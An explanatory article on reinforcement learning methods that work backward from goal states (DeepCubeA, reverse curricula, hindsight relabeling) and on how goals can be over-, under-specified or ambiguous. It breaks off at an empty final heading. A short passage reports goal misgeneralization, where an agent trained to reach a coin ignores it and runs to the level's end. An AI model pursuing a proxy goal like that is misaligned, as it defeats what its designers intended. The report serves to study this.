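# Training agents backward from a goal state, and what happens when the goal is ambiguous

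## What a goal state is, and how it can be ambiguous

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error from a numerical score. Someone usually has to write the rule that assigns the score, which is hard to do well for many tasks. In some methods, the designer instead supplies a goal state, such as a solved Rubik's cube or a block sitting in its slot. The method then either works backward from that state to find how far away every other situation is, or treats situations the agent reached by accident as though they had been the goal. Both approaches depend on the goal being right. If it specifies too much, too little or the wrong thing, the agent may fail visibly, or it may learn wrong values with no outward sign.

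### States, rewards and values

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a robot at a bench, it includes the positions of the objects, the angles of the arm's joints and the speed of anything that moves. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. It leads to a next state, sometimes partly by chance, and gives the agent a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

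The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, and later rewards normally count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total from time t onward is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step is worth 0.81 now. The *value* of a state is the average total the agent can expect from there under a given policy. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating values, because an agent that has them, and can predict where its actions lead, can act well by comparing the options in front of it.

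When the task is to reach a goal, the simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that receive the goal as an extra input, Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022) describe the usual form, which gives a reward of 1 if the agent's state is within a small distance ε of the goal. They also point out that the agent gains nothing from a failed attempt. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0, so the value estimates never change and no action looks better than any other. An untrained agent rarely or never reaches its goal, and according to *A tale of two goals* (2025) this can prevent learning completely.

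Suppose the goal is twenty correct moves away and any wrong move sends the agent back to the start. An agent that picks the right move half the time needs about 2.1 million moves, on average, to get its first reward, and each additional move required roughly doubles that number. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) reports a test on a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. The search time of an "epsilon-greedy" agent, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, grew exponentially with the length of the chain. For an agent with a separate objective for exploring, search time grew only linearly.

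This depends partly on how the designer writes the reward. Earlier analyses had concluded that an agent with no prior information needs at least exponential time for such searches. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the problem becomes tractable if the designer penalizes every action or changes the agent's initial value estimates. With estimates that begin at zero and a penalty of 1 per step, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it has not, so it tries new actions. In the chain experiment, the epsilon-greedy agent did about as well as the explorer once every non-goal state carried a penalty of 1. But "tractable" here means polynomial in the number of states, so the result helps little with a Rubik's cube, which has 43 quintillion positions.

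Another remedy is to reward the agent for getting closer to the goal. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward based on plain distance can trap the agent wherever it must first move away from the goal to reach it, as when a wall blocks the way. A useful measure of distance has to account for the moves available to the agent.

### Working backward along a corridor

The *cost-to-go* of a state is the smallest number of steps, or the smallest total cost, from that state to the nearest goal state. For example, in a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D, the agent can move one cell left or right, and D is the goal. D starts with a cost-to-go of 0, and the other cells start at infinity because no route is known yet. An algorithm then repeatedly sets the cost-to-go of each cell other than D to one plus the lowest cost-to-go among its neighbours. Each update of a single cell is called a *backup*.

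| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| After pass 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0 |
| After pass 2 | ∞ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the first pass only C changes, since only C has D as a neighbor. B's neighbors are both still at infinity. B changes on the second pass, using C's new number, and A changes on the third, using B's. A fourth pass would change nothing. The numbers have spread from the goal one cell per pass, without any agent having to find D by chance. To act, the agent steps to the neighboring cell with the lowest number. Discounted values give the same ordering on another scale. With a reward of 1 for entering D and γ = 0.9, C is worth 1, B 0.9 and A 0.81.

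The rule also applies when actions have unequal costs. *Backward value iteration* (LaValle, 2020) works through a five-state example in which one state first receives a cost of 4, for moving directly to the goal. In the fuller treatment, *Optimal Plans of Unspecified Lengths* (LaValle, 2020), later passes correct this provisional figure to 2, because a route through a neighboring state has a lower total cost. Another state has no path to the goal, so its cost stays infinite however long the calculation runs.

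Each pass takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, so nobody can fill in such a table for a large puzzle. Practical methods replace the table with a learned function and train it toward targets that include its own earlier estimates, which is called *bootstrapping*. In both versions, the designer specifies the goal only by choosing which state gets the zero. If the designer gives C the zero by mistake, the method still fills in the corridor without any problem, but the distances it correctly computes are to the wrong cell.

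### Three things people call the goal

Suppose someone wants a robot to put a cube on a tray and gives it a photograph of the cube on the tray. The photograph also shows the robot's arm folded to the left with its gripper open, because the arm happened to be in that position when the person took it.

The *intended goal* is the set of all states this person would accept, which are those with the cube resting on the tray and the arm anywhere. The *reference state* is the one state in the photograph. The *success test* is the rule for deciding whether a state counts as reaching the goal. In conversation, people call all three "the goal", which causes a good deal of confusion.

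In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) define a standard robot task, which is to bring a room or a tabletop into a specified condition. They distinguish the set of acceptable end states from the specification the agent receives, which may be a picture, a sentence or a list of coordinates. Scoring is separate from both and uses yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the plate is on the table. In simulation, the experimenter can usually score against the whole acceptable set. On physical hardware, they caution, this may be infeasible, so the success test there can easily be a stand-in for what the designer wants.

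*Where do goals come from?* (2014) had already defined a goal as an equivalence set of world states, because some variables do not matter to the goal. In the photograph, the arm's pose is such a *nuisance variable*, present in the reference state but irrelevant to success.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, turn the distinction into a formula. Write the current state s and the reference state g as lists of D numbers, and add a mask q, a list of D zeros and ones in which a one marks a number that counts. The success test is then

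(1/|q|) · Σ qᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where |q| is the number of ones and ε is a tolerance. The reference state supplies the desired values and the mask settles which of them matter. If the robot's state has ten numbers, three for the cube's position and seven for the arm's joints, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible masks. The photograph passes the test under every one of them, so the photograph alone cannot reveal which one the person had in mind.

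A learner could work out only part of the mask for itself. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) requires an encoding of a goal to keep enough information for optimal action and discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal, so that the agent attends to the part of the state it can control. That would remove a flicker in the lighting but not the pose of the arm, which the robot controls and must match to reach the pictured state exactly. The pose is irrelevant only because the person doesn't care about it, and the learner can't discover that from any amount of data about the bench.

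### How the specified goal can be wrong

The *specified goal* is the set of states that pass the success test. It has an error wherever it differs from the intended set.

An *over-specified* goal requires more than the designer wants, so it excludes acceptable states. If the test compares the whole photograph, for example, the robot can place the cube squarely on the tray and still fail because its arm is on the right. An *under-specified* goal requires too little, so it admits unacceptable states. If the test checks only that the cube overlaps the tray in the camera image, the robot can pass by holding the cube in the air between the camera and the tray. Goal images are prone to under-specification. Batra and colleagues note that an object hidden from view could be in any number of places, and that an image may not show that one object belongs inside another. They suggest using a series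 of images from well-chosen camera positions to reduce the ambiguity.

One test can have both faults, as the formula above does when applied to all ten numbers with a tolerance of 0.01. If the cube is in exactly the right place but each of the seven joints is half a radian off, the score is 0.175 and the robot fails. If the arm matches perfectly but the cube is 30 centimeters to the side, off the tray, the score is 0.3² / 10 = 0.009 and the robot passes. A mask that keeps only the cube's three coordinates reverses both results. A careful engineer would rescale meters and radians before adding them, but irrelevant coordinates would still reduce the weight of the relevant ones.

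A *misplaced* goal shares no state with the intended one. Suppose somebody moves the tray after taking the photograph, but the test still checks whether the cube is at the old coordinates, where there is now only bare bench. The agent can then pass the test only by putting the cube where the person doesn't want it.

An *unreachable* goal is one the agent cannot attain, either from its current state or from any state. The photograph might show a different robot with a longer arm, in a pose this one cannot adopt. Or the cube may have rolled off the bench, so a goal that was reachable this morning no longer is. A goal with any of the other errors can also be unreachable, and so can a perfectly specified one. Sometimes this is easy to catch. In an example from *SG-CoT* (2026), a robot planning system built on a language model, the user asks for a blue block to go inside a purple bowl. The system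 searches its inventory of the scene, finds no purple bowl, and asks where the block should go instead. That check works because the request names an object the system can look up, but it has no entry to look up for an impossible arm pose in a photograph.

The last case is a description that fits several different states. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) defines ambiguity as the case in which an expression has two or more distinct interpretations. Nearly every useful goal can be met by many states, which is a problem only when the person would accept just some of them. If there are two identical trays on the bench and the person means the left one, a learner that accepts either tray has an under-specified goal, while a learner that settles on the right-hand tray has a misplaced one. In another exchange from *SG-CoT*, the user asks the robot to move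 a red block "away", and the system asks where exactly. It needed to ask only if the user had a particular spot in mind and didn't just want the block gone.

How to resolve an ambiguous goal depends on where the missing information is. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes cases where the camera has not captured enough of the scene from cases where the scene is clear but the user's preference is unclear. Its robot can take another look, ask a question or commit to a target. A method that trains on a fixed goal state has in effect committed to a target before training starts.

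All of these are faults in the specified goal. But even when the specification is correct, an agent can learn to pursue a different goal that produces good results in training and bad ones in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this *goal misgeneralization* in their paper *Goal Misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran capably to the end.

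The two problems can look alike from the outside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece or any cheese, and more generally how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. A robot that always folds its arm to the left before it finishes may have an over-specified goal, or a correct goal and a habit from training runs that happened to end that way. Someone has to inspect the success test to find out which.

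## Methods that start at the goal and work outward

The backward calculation on the corridor updates every cell, but a Rubik's cube has far too many positions to update them all. *Autodidactic iteration*, a method for puzzles, scrambles the solved puzzle at random and learns values for the positions it reaches. *Reverse curriculum generation* places a robot at the goal, moves it away at random and trains it to return from increasing distances.

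### Scrambling the solved cube

McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, trained a neural network, which is a function with a great many adjustable parameters. It takes a cube position and returns an estimate v of the position's value, plus a probability for each of the 12 possible moves (a quarter turn of any of the six faces, in either direction). The reward is +1 for a move that solves the cube and −1 for any other move, with no discounting. One round of training has four steps:

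1. Start from the solved cube, make k random moves and keep the position after each one. Do this many times over. For each position x, record D(x), the number of random moves that led to it.
2. From each position, try all 12 moves in a simulator and use the current network to estimate the value of each resulting position.
3. Add the reward for each move to the estimate for the position it leads to. The largest of the 12 sums becomes the value target for x, and the move that produced it becomes the target for the move probabilities.
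4. Adjust the network toward these targets, giving each position a weight of 1/D(x), and begin again with the adjusted network.

In symbols, the value target is

y(x) = max over moves a of [ R(x′) + v(x′) ]

where x′ is the position that move a leads to. The target contains the network's own estimate, so this is bootstrapping.

In a simple example, every estimate starts at 0 and the scramble is a single clockwise turn of the right face. Turning the face back solves the cube, so that move scores 1 + 0 = 1. The other 11 moves each score −1 + 0 = −1. The target is 1, and the network is trained to imitate the correct move.

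The second scramble turns the right face and then the top face. No single move solves this position, so at first all 12 moves score −1 and the target doesn't show which is best. Once the network has learned the value 1 for the first scramble, undoing the top turn scores −1 + 1 = 0. The other moves lead to positions three turns from solved, and once the network has learned that those are worth −1, these moves score −2. The target then becomes a value of 0 and the move that undoes the top turn. In general, a position d turns from solved is worth 2 − d, and the correct values spread outward from the solved cube as they did along the corridor.

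### Does the solved cube have a fixed value?

The arithmetic above used a value of 0 for the solved cube. This is the usual convention, since an attempt ends at the goal and no more reward can follow. But the formula and pseudocode that McAleer and colleagues published take v for the solved cube from the network, as they do for any other position.

Read literally, this does not determine the overall level of the values. If the network gives the solved cube the value c, positions one turn away get 1 + c, positions two turns away get c, and each further turn lowers the value by 1. The solved cube can also appear among the training positions, because a random turn sometimes cancels the one before it. Its target is then −1 + (1 + c) = c, so every equation holds for any c.

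The effect appears in an exact table of values whose entries are all updated at once. Each cell below lists the values of positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 turns from solved.

| | Solved cube updated like the rest | Solved cube held at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| After pass 1 | −1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 1, −1, −1 |
| After pass 2 | 0, 0, 0, −2 | 0, 1, 0, −2 |
| After pass 3 | −1, 1, −1, −1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |

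The right-hand column is correct by the third pass, while the left-hand column oscillates forever. A network that moves only part of the way toward each target would damp the oscillation. The best moves are also the same for every c, because the reward still marks the goal position. So a floating level need not cause harm by itself.

It could do harm when combined with a network's tendency to give similar inputs similar outputs. A quarter turn moves only 8 of the cube's 20 movable pieces, so the solved cube closely resembles its neighbors. If training raises the neighbors' estimates to one above the solved cube's, and the solved cube's estimate rises with them, the neighbors' next target is higher still. Training on the solved cube's own target pushes its estimate back down, but this happens only when a scramble cancels itself out.

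McAleer and colleagues report that training sometimes diverged completely or settled on a useless solution, and that they saw no more divergence after they introduced the 1/D weights. I don't think the evidence supports the missing zero as the main cause of these failures.

The weights favor positions one turn from solved, whose targets depend directly on the solved cube's unfixed value. The solved cube gets a weight of at most 1/2, because returning to it takes at least two moves. If the failure to fix its value at zero had been driving the estimates upward, the weights should have made the problem worse. Perhaps the program did fix the value at zero and the paper doesn't mention it.

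In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration*, a later version of the work, McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to the network. They argue that the true values vary smoothly from position to position but the intermediate estimates rarely do, so a neural network fits them badly. They think the weights help by concentrating training on positions with more trustworthy targets. They don't prove this, but it fits what happened with the successor system, DeepCubeA, which fixes the goal's value at zero and still sometimes became unstable when its designers refreshed the estimates in the targets too often.

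### From values to solutions

Konen (2022) points out in *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* that the trained network alone cannot solve every cube. McAleer and colleagues therefore use it to guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible move sequences from the scrambled cube. On each pass, the program works down the tree by choosing the move with the highest score at each position. A move's score is the best value found beyond it so far plus a bonus, which grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks the more often the program has tried it. When the program reaches a position it has not yet expanded, it adds the 12 positions that follow and passes the network's value estimate back up the path, where each move keeps the highest value it has received. Once the program finds the solved cube, it runs a second search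 for the shortest route through the tree. This second search shortened the median solution by 3 moves.

This 2018 result was the first success of its kind. The network trained for 44 hours on about 8 billion cubes, counting repeats. The solver solved all 640 test cubes within an hour each, with a median solution of 30 moves, although no cube needs more than 26 quarter turns. Its median time was 10 minutes, while the Kociemba solver, which relies on human knowledge of the cube's mathematics, took less than a second. The learned solver's solutions were at least as short as Kociemba's on 55% of the cubes. On 100 easier cubes, scrambled with only 15 moves, it found a shortest solution 74% of the time.

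Others had mixed results with the approach. In Packt's *The code outline*, a programmer who reimplemented the 2018 method for a book found few details of the training settings, had to guess many of them, and got very different results. Konen tried a related method on a single processor, using a kind of network that needs much less computation. This method solved the 2×2×2 cube completely, but could not reliably solve the standard cube after more than 15 scrambling moves.

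### DeepCubeA and its successors

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, simplified the method. DeepCubeA drops the move probabilities and learns only the cost-to-go J, with a cost of 1 per move:

J(x) = min over moves a of [ 1 + J(x′) ], with J(goal) = 0

This is the corridor rule with a network in place of the table. Training uses two copies of the network's parameters, one that changes continually and one that supplies the estimates in the targets. Every 5,000 rounds, the program checks the first copy's error and copies its parameters to the second only if the error has fallen below 0.05, so the network has to fit one set of targets reasonably well before the targets change. Scrambles are 1 to 30 moves long, with every length equally likely.

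DeepCubeA solves a cube with a weighted form of A* search. It keeps a list of positions to explore and ranks them by the estimated cost-to-go plus 0.6 times the number of moves already made. It solved all 1,000 test cubes, taking about 24 seconds each on average, and 60.3% of its solutions were as short as possible. The rest were two or four moves too long. Training took 36 hours and 10 billion examples. Estimates for positions close to the goal became accurate first. Estimates for positions farther away stayed less accurate but still ranked the positions correctly by difficulty.

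*Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, 2021) removed the values as well. Its network predicts the last random move that led to a scrambled position. To solve a cube, the program reverses the predicted move, predicts again, and continues until the cube is solved. This works because a given short route is more likely than a given long one. With 12 equally likely moves, a given two-move scramble has a probability of 1 in 144, and a given four-move scramble 1 in 20,736. The most likely last move therefore tends to lie on a short route to the solved state. But many long routes can together be more likely than a short one, so the program follows up to 262,144 partial solutions at once and ranks each by the product of its moves' probabilities.

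Takano found shortest solutions for 69.6% of the same test cubes, compared with 65.0% for an updated release of DeepCubeA. The method used a fifth as many training examples as DeepCubeA, and its search examined about half as many positions. Its training targets are actual scramble moves rather than estimates, so errors cannot spread from one target to the next and the problem of a floating level does not arise. The method uses the solved cube only to start the scrambles and to end the search.

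*The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes a free package that now makes much of this available. The user supplies a program that generates problems, computes the result of a move and tests for success. DeepXube then trains a network and searches with it. The training target is exactly 0 for any state in the goal set, which may have many members. The estimates used in the targets all start at zero, so every unsolved position first gets a target of 1, and the targets for positions two moves from the goal can rise to 2 after the next refresh. DeepXube can also train directly on the lengths of random walks, without bootstrapping.

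DeepXube can also set the maximum scramble length automatically. It starts at one move and doubles the maximum each time the search solves half of its training problems. Robotics researchers had used success rates in a similar way several years earlier to decide how far from the goal to train.

### Reverse curricula for robots

A robot arm's joints can turn by any amount, so it has no fixed list of moves to try, and a task such as putting a ring on a peg may need hundreds of small actions in a row. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) start the robot at the goal and gradually move its starting point away.

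They assume that the trainer can reset the robot to any state before an attempt, and that someone supplies at least one state in the goal set, which serves as the reference state. They also assume that random actions have some chance of leading from the reference state to every starting state that matters, and from each of those back to the reference state. The method also needs a success test to assign the reward, which is again 1 or 0. In their experiments, the test accepts states within a set distance of the goal.

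The list of starting states starts with only the reference state. In each round, the program picks a state from the list, resets the robot there and takes 50 random actions, saving every state on the way. It repeats this until it has saved 10,000 states, then draws 200 of them and adds 100 from a store of earlier starting states. A standard learning algorithm then trains the policy, using these 300 states as starting points.

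Next the program selects which starting states to build on. An attempt earns at most a single reward of 1, so the average reward from a state is the success rate there. The program keeps states with a rate between 0.1 and 0.9, because the robot has little left to learn from a state where it succeeds 19 times out of 20, and nothing to learn from yet in a state where it never succeeds. The states it keeps become the seeds for the next random walks. To save time, the program estimates the success rates from the training attempts, so they are rough.

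The method also adds the selected states to the store of earlier ones and replays them in later training. Without this replay, a policy that trains only on distant starts could forget how to finish the task from nearby. Besides adding variety, the random walks ensure that every new start is physically possible, because the robot reached it by acting. A small arbitrary change to the joint angles, by contrast, could put the arm inside a table.

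Florensa and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks:

- A point had to travel to within 30 centimeters of a spot at the end of a G-shaped maze.
- A four-legged robot had to bring its center of mass to within 50 centimeters of a spot at the end of a U-shaped maze.
- A seven-jointed arm had to fit a ring over a 15-centimeter peg and bring it to within 3 centimeters of the bottom.
- The same kind of arm had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it forward and turn it back.

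The baseline was the same learning algorithm with starting states drawn from the whole test range. In the point maze, its results varied widely between runs because some policies learned to approach the goal from only one side. On the four-legged robot, it learned more slowly than the reverse method. On the arm tasks, it succeeded from about 10% of starting states with the ring and 2% with the key, all of them very close to the goal, while the reverse method succeeded from a wide range of distant starts on both tasks.

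Those baseline figures are even weaker than they look. About 14% of the starting states in the ring test set already had the ring on the peg, and 22% of those in the key test set had the key somewhere in the keyhole. So the baseline failed from roughly nine in ten of the states in which the key was already in the keyhole. But the tests also favor the reverse method somewhat. Sampling joint angles directly produces mostly impossible poses, so Florensa and colleagues generated the test states with long random walks from the reference state. Starting states that such walks seldom reach would also seldom appear in the tests.

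When the program built on all its previous starting states, without selecting by success rate, it still beat the baseline but learned more slowly. In the point maze, the researchers could sample the whole space and measure success rates directly. This did better than the random walks but was orders of magnitude less efficient. They also tried adding a penalty for distance from the reference state. It made little difference on the ring task but considerably hurt performance on the key task, where the key has to make turns that plain distance does not capture.

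### Models, resets and one-way moves

Autodidactic iteration needs a model that can compute the result of every move from any position, both to set its targets and to search. This is easy for a cube but impractical for an arm with a continuous range of actions. Reverse curriculum generation doesn't need to predict results, because it runs the actions and records what happens. However, it does need to reset the system to chosen starting states, such as a key halfway into a lock. A simulator can do this instantly, but in a workshop somebody has to do it by hand. Both methods also rely on a single reference state and have no step for checking that it is what the designer meant.

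Reversibility matters for both methods because they collect states by moving away from the goal, while the agent has to travel toward it. Suppose the corridor had a one-way door from C into D. The agent could still reach D from every cell, but a random walk starting at D could never leave, so neither method would collect A, B or C.

The puzzle methods can get around this if someone writes a program for the backward moves. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, a box in a corner is stuck for good. Agostinelli and colleagues generated their training positions by starting from the finished puzzle and pulling the boxes. The network still learned to estimate how far a position was from the solution using ordinary pushes, and DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test puzzles. Reverse curriculum generation has no equivalent step. If a ring snaps onto its peg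 and random actions cannot remove it, the trainer would have to supply other starting states.

One-way moves can also lead the random walk into a trap. If the corridor has a pit beside B, a walk from D may fall in, and the agent can never reach the goal from there. DeepCubeA's rule sets the target distance for each state in the pit to one more than the estimate for another state in the pit. If the estimates start at zero, the targets climb to 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, since the true distance is infinite. Takano's network would learn to predict the fall as the last move, but the program could not reverse it. A reverse curriculum handles this case better. The success rate in the pit is 0, below the lower limit, so the program discards those states and loses only the time spent on them.

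Some problems, including many robot tasks and chemical reactions, are hard to run backward. For these, DeepXube can instead pick a starting state, walk forward at random and derive a goal from the state where the walk ends, so every training goal is reachable. Agostinelli cautions that where dead ends are common, most of these walks may finish in one, and the network will train on a narrow part of the problem.

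## Methods that treat reached states as goals

DeepXube can use the end of a random walk as its goal, but the idea is much older. Autodidactic iteration and reverse curricula train for a single goal, so a new goal requires retraining. If the value function instead takes the goal as an input, every state the agent reaches can serve as an example of success, even if it wasn't the intended goal.

### Making the goal an input

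Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for goals that keep changing, such as the destinations of a delivery robot. It keeps a table, DG(s, a, g), of the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and then acts as well as possible. The entry is 0 when s is already the goal. After a step from s to s′, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way toward

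1 + min over actions a′ of DG(s′, a′, g)

which is the corridor rule with the goal as an extra index.

The agent's goal influences which action it takes, but not where that action leads. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling therefore describes a method that updates the entries for all goals after every step. Suppose an agent in the corridor is heading for D and steps from B to C. For goal D, the target is 1 plus the estimate from C. For goal C, the target is exactly 1, so the agent has learned how to reach a cell it was only passing through. For goal A, the target is 1 plus the estimate from C to A, so the agent will eventually learn that stepping right is a poor way to get to A. With changing goals, this method needed roughly a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. However, the table grows with the square of the number of states, so a world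 with a million states would need a trillion entries for each action.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a neural network that takes the goal as an input and can estimate values for goals it has never trained on. This is a *goal-conditioned value function*. Its output Q(s, a, g) estimates the discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then pursuing g. The bootstrapped target is

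y(s, a, g) = R(s′, g) + γ(s′, g) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)

Here R is 1 if s′ is the goal and 0 otherwise. The discount γ has its usual value except at the goal, where it is 0. The target for a step that reaches the goal is therefore exactly 1 and doesn't depend on an estimate, so the overall level of the values can't drift as it could with the solved cube.

In one experiment, Schaul and colleagues gave the network correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested it on goals in the fourth. Its policy scored 24% on a scale where random moves score 0% and the best possible policy scores 100%. In a different maze, they trained the network with the bootstrapped target instead. It generalized well after seeing about a quarter of all state-goal pairs, but it never became optimal. They warn that combining bootstrapping with generalization across goals tends to make learning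 unstable. They chose to "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from" and mostly used individual states as goals.

### Relabeling one failed episode

A network that takes goals as inputs still learns little if the agent never reaches the goals it receives. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by changing the goal in the stored data. The *commanded goal* is the one the agent was pursuing, and an *achieved goal* is one satisfied by a state it reached. *Hindsight relabeling* replaces the commanded goal with an achieved goal and recomputes the reward.

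Suppose a robot has to push a box along a line to the 60-centimeter mark. The reward for each step is 0 if the box ends within 5 centimeters of the goal and −1 otherwise. The episode has four steps, and on the last one the robot drags the box back a little.

| Step | Box moves from, to | Reward for commanded goal, 60 | Reward for achieved goal, 30 | Reward for achieved goal, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
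| 1 | 0, 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 10, 20 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 40, 30 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With the commanded goal, every step looks equally bad. With 30 as the goal, the same four steps form a successful episode. The program stores the steps under both goals and trains on a mixture. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways to choose the achieved goals:

- *Final* uses the state at the end of the episode, so all four steps get the goal 30.
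- *Future* draws k goals at random for each step from the states that came after it. Step 3 can get 40 or 30, but not 10.
- *Episode* draws k goals from anywhere in the same episode. Step 3 could get the goal 10, which the box had already left behind.
- *Random* draws k goals from all the states seen in training so far. If another episode left the box at 80, step 3 could get that goal and still earn −1.

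Training then uses the same kind of bootstrapped target as before, but with the new goal and reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a discount of 0.98 at every state, including the goal. This still determines the absolute level of the values. If the box can stay at the goal, the value c there satisfies c = 0 + 0.98c, so c = 0. If the box never reaches the goal, the value is −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50.

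Relabeling works only with *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. The robot was trying to reach 60 when it took these steps, and an agent aiming for 30 might have acted differently, but the box would have responded to each push in the same way. When outcomes depend on chance, choosing the goal after seeing the result can bias the value estimates.

With the *final* choice, every relabeled episode contains a success, even if the commanded goal is unreachable. Rewards in the relabeled data therefore can't show whether the agent is getting better at reaching the commanded goals, so someone has to measure that separately.

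### The pushing, sliding and lifting experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a particular pattern. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task for up to 13 bits. With relabeling, the same agent solved it for up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

They then used a simulated seven-jointed arm on three tasks. The base algorithm was a standard one for continuous actions called DDPG.

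| Task | Where the targets were | Distance that counted as success | Base algorithm | With *future* relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box | A 30 × 30 cm square on the table | 7 cm | Failed | Nearly perfect |
| Hit a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach | A 60 × 60 cm square | 20 cm | Failed | Nearly perfect |
| Pick up a box and hold it in the air | 10 to 45 cm up, over a 30 × 30 cm square | 7 cm | Failed | Nearly perfect |

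The base algorithm with a bonus for visiting rare states made some progress on sliding and none on pushing or lifting. All the relabeling choices except *random* solved pushing and lifting almost perfectly, but only *future* did the same for sliding. It worked best with k at 4 or 8. Above 8, performance fell because too few stored steps kept their commanded goals.

The sliding task tolerates an error of 20 centimeters. A circle with that radius covers about 35% of the target square, so a policy that always stopped the puck in the middle would succeed about a third of the time. A nearly perfect score still requires aiming, but much less precisely than in the pushing task.

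For the lifting result, half of the training episodes started from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box, because at first the researchers couldn't train the task any other way. This resembles a reverse curriculum with a single extra starting state. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, published later the same year (2017), dropped that starting state and reported that relabeling alone then failed every time. Andrychowicz and colleagues had meanwhile found that relabeling could work without that starting state if some of the targets were on the table and others in the air.

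The choice of goals and reward also affected learning. Relabeling helped even when every episode had the same commanded goal, but the agent learned faster with a variety of goals. When the researchers replaced the yes-or-no reward with one based on distance to the goal, the agent failed on all three tasks with or without relabeling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, since a clumsy push could move it the wrong way and reduce the reward.

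They also tested the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 centimeter in the observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

In all these experiments, the goal was three numbers giving the object's position. The designers set the mask described earlier by hand before training began, leaving out other parts of the state, including the arm's joint angles, the object's rotation and the speed of everything that moved. The results are therefore good evidence that relabeling works once someone has decided what counts as success, but they don't show how well it works when the goal is badly chosen. If the designers had wanted the box upright, a box on its side would still have passed the test. Relabeling would have repeated the omission in every artificial success, because it computes the new rewards with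 the same test.

### Telling states that followed from states that did not

Relabeling, as described so far, adds data to a learner that still uses rewards and bootstrapping. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a learner can work without either. Its network takes a state s, an action a and a possible future state, and learns to tell whether that state came after s and a.

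Each training example pairs s and a with two states. The positive example s⁺ comes from later in the same episode, with nearer states more likely than distant ones. The program draws the gap k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so the discount reappears as a preference for the near future. The negative example s⁻ is a future state from a randomly chosen point in the data. The objective is to maximize the average of

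log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the network's output f into a probability. The output itself is an inner product of two learned lists of numbers, one computed from s and a and the other from the future state.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best possible f is

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of being in state g after taking action a in s, and p(g) is how common g is among future states in general. If g makes up 1% of future states overall but 4% of those after a particular action, the ratio is 4 and f is about 1.39. If another action raises the share only to 2%, f is about 0.69 and the policy should prefer the first action. The general frequency p(g) is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the choice.

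How common each goal is in the data matters when comparing outputs for different goals. A ratio of 4 for a very rare state can mean a lower probability than a ratio of 2 for a common one, so a high f doesn't mean that the agent will probably reach the goal. The probabilities also describe how the agent behaved while collecting the data, when it was pursuing many different goals, not how well it could do if it pursued g from the start. The agent improves by learning to choose actions with a high f, collecting new data and training again. If a goal never appears in the data, the objective doesn't directly constrain f for that goal, and the output depends on how the network generalizes from other states.

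### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

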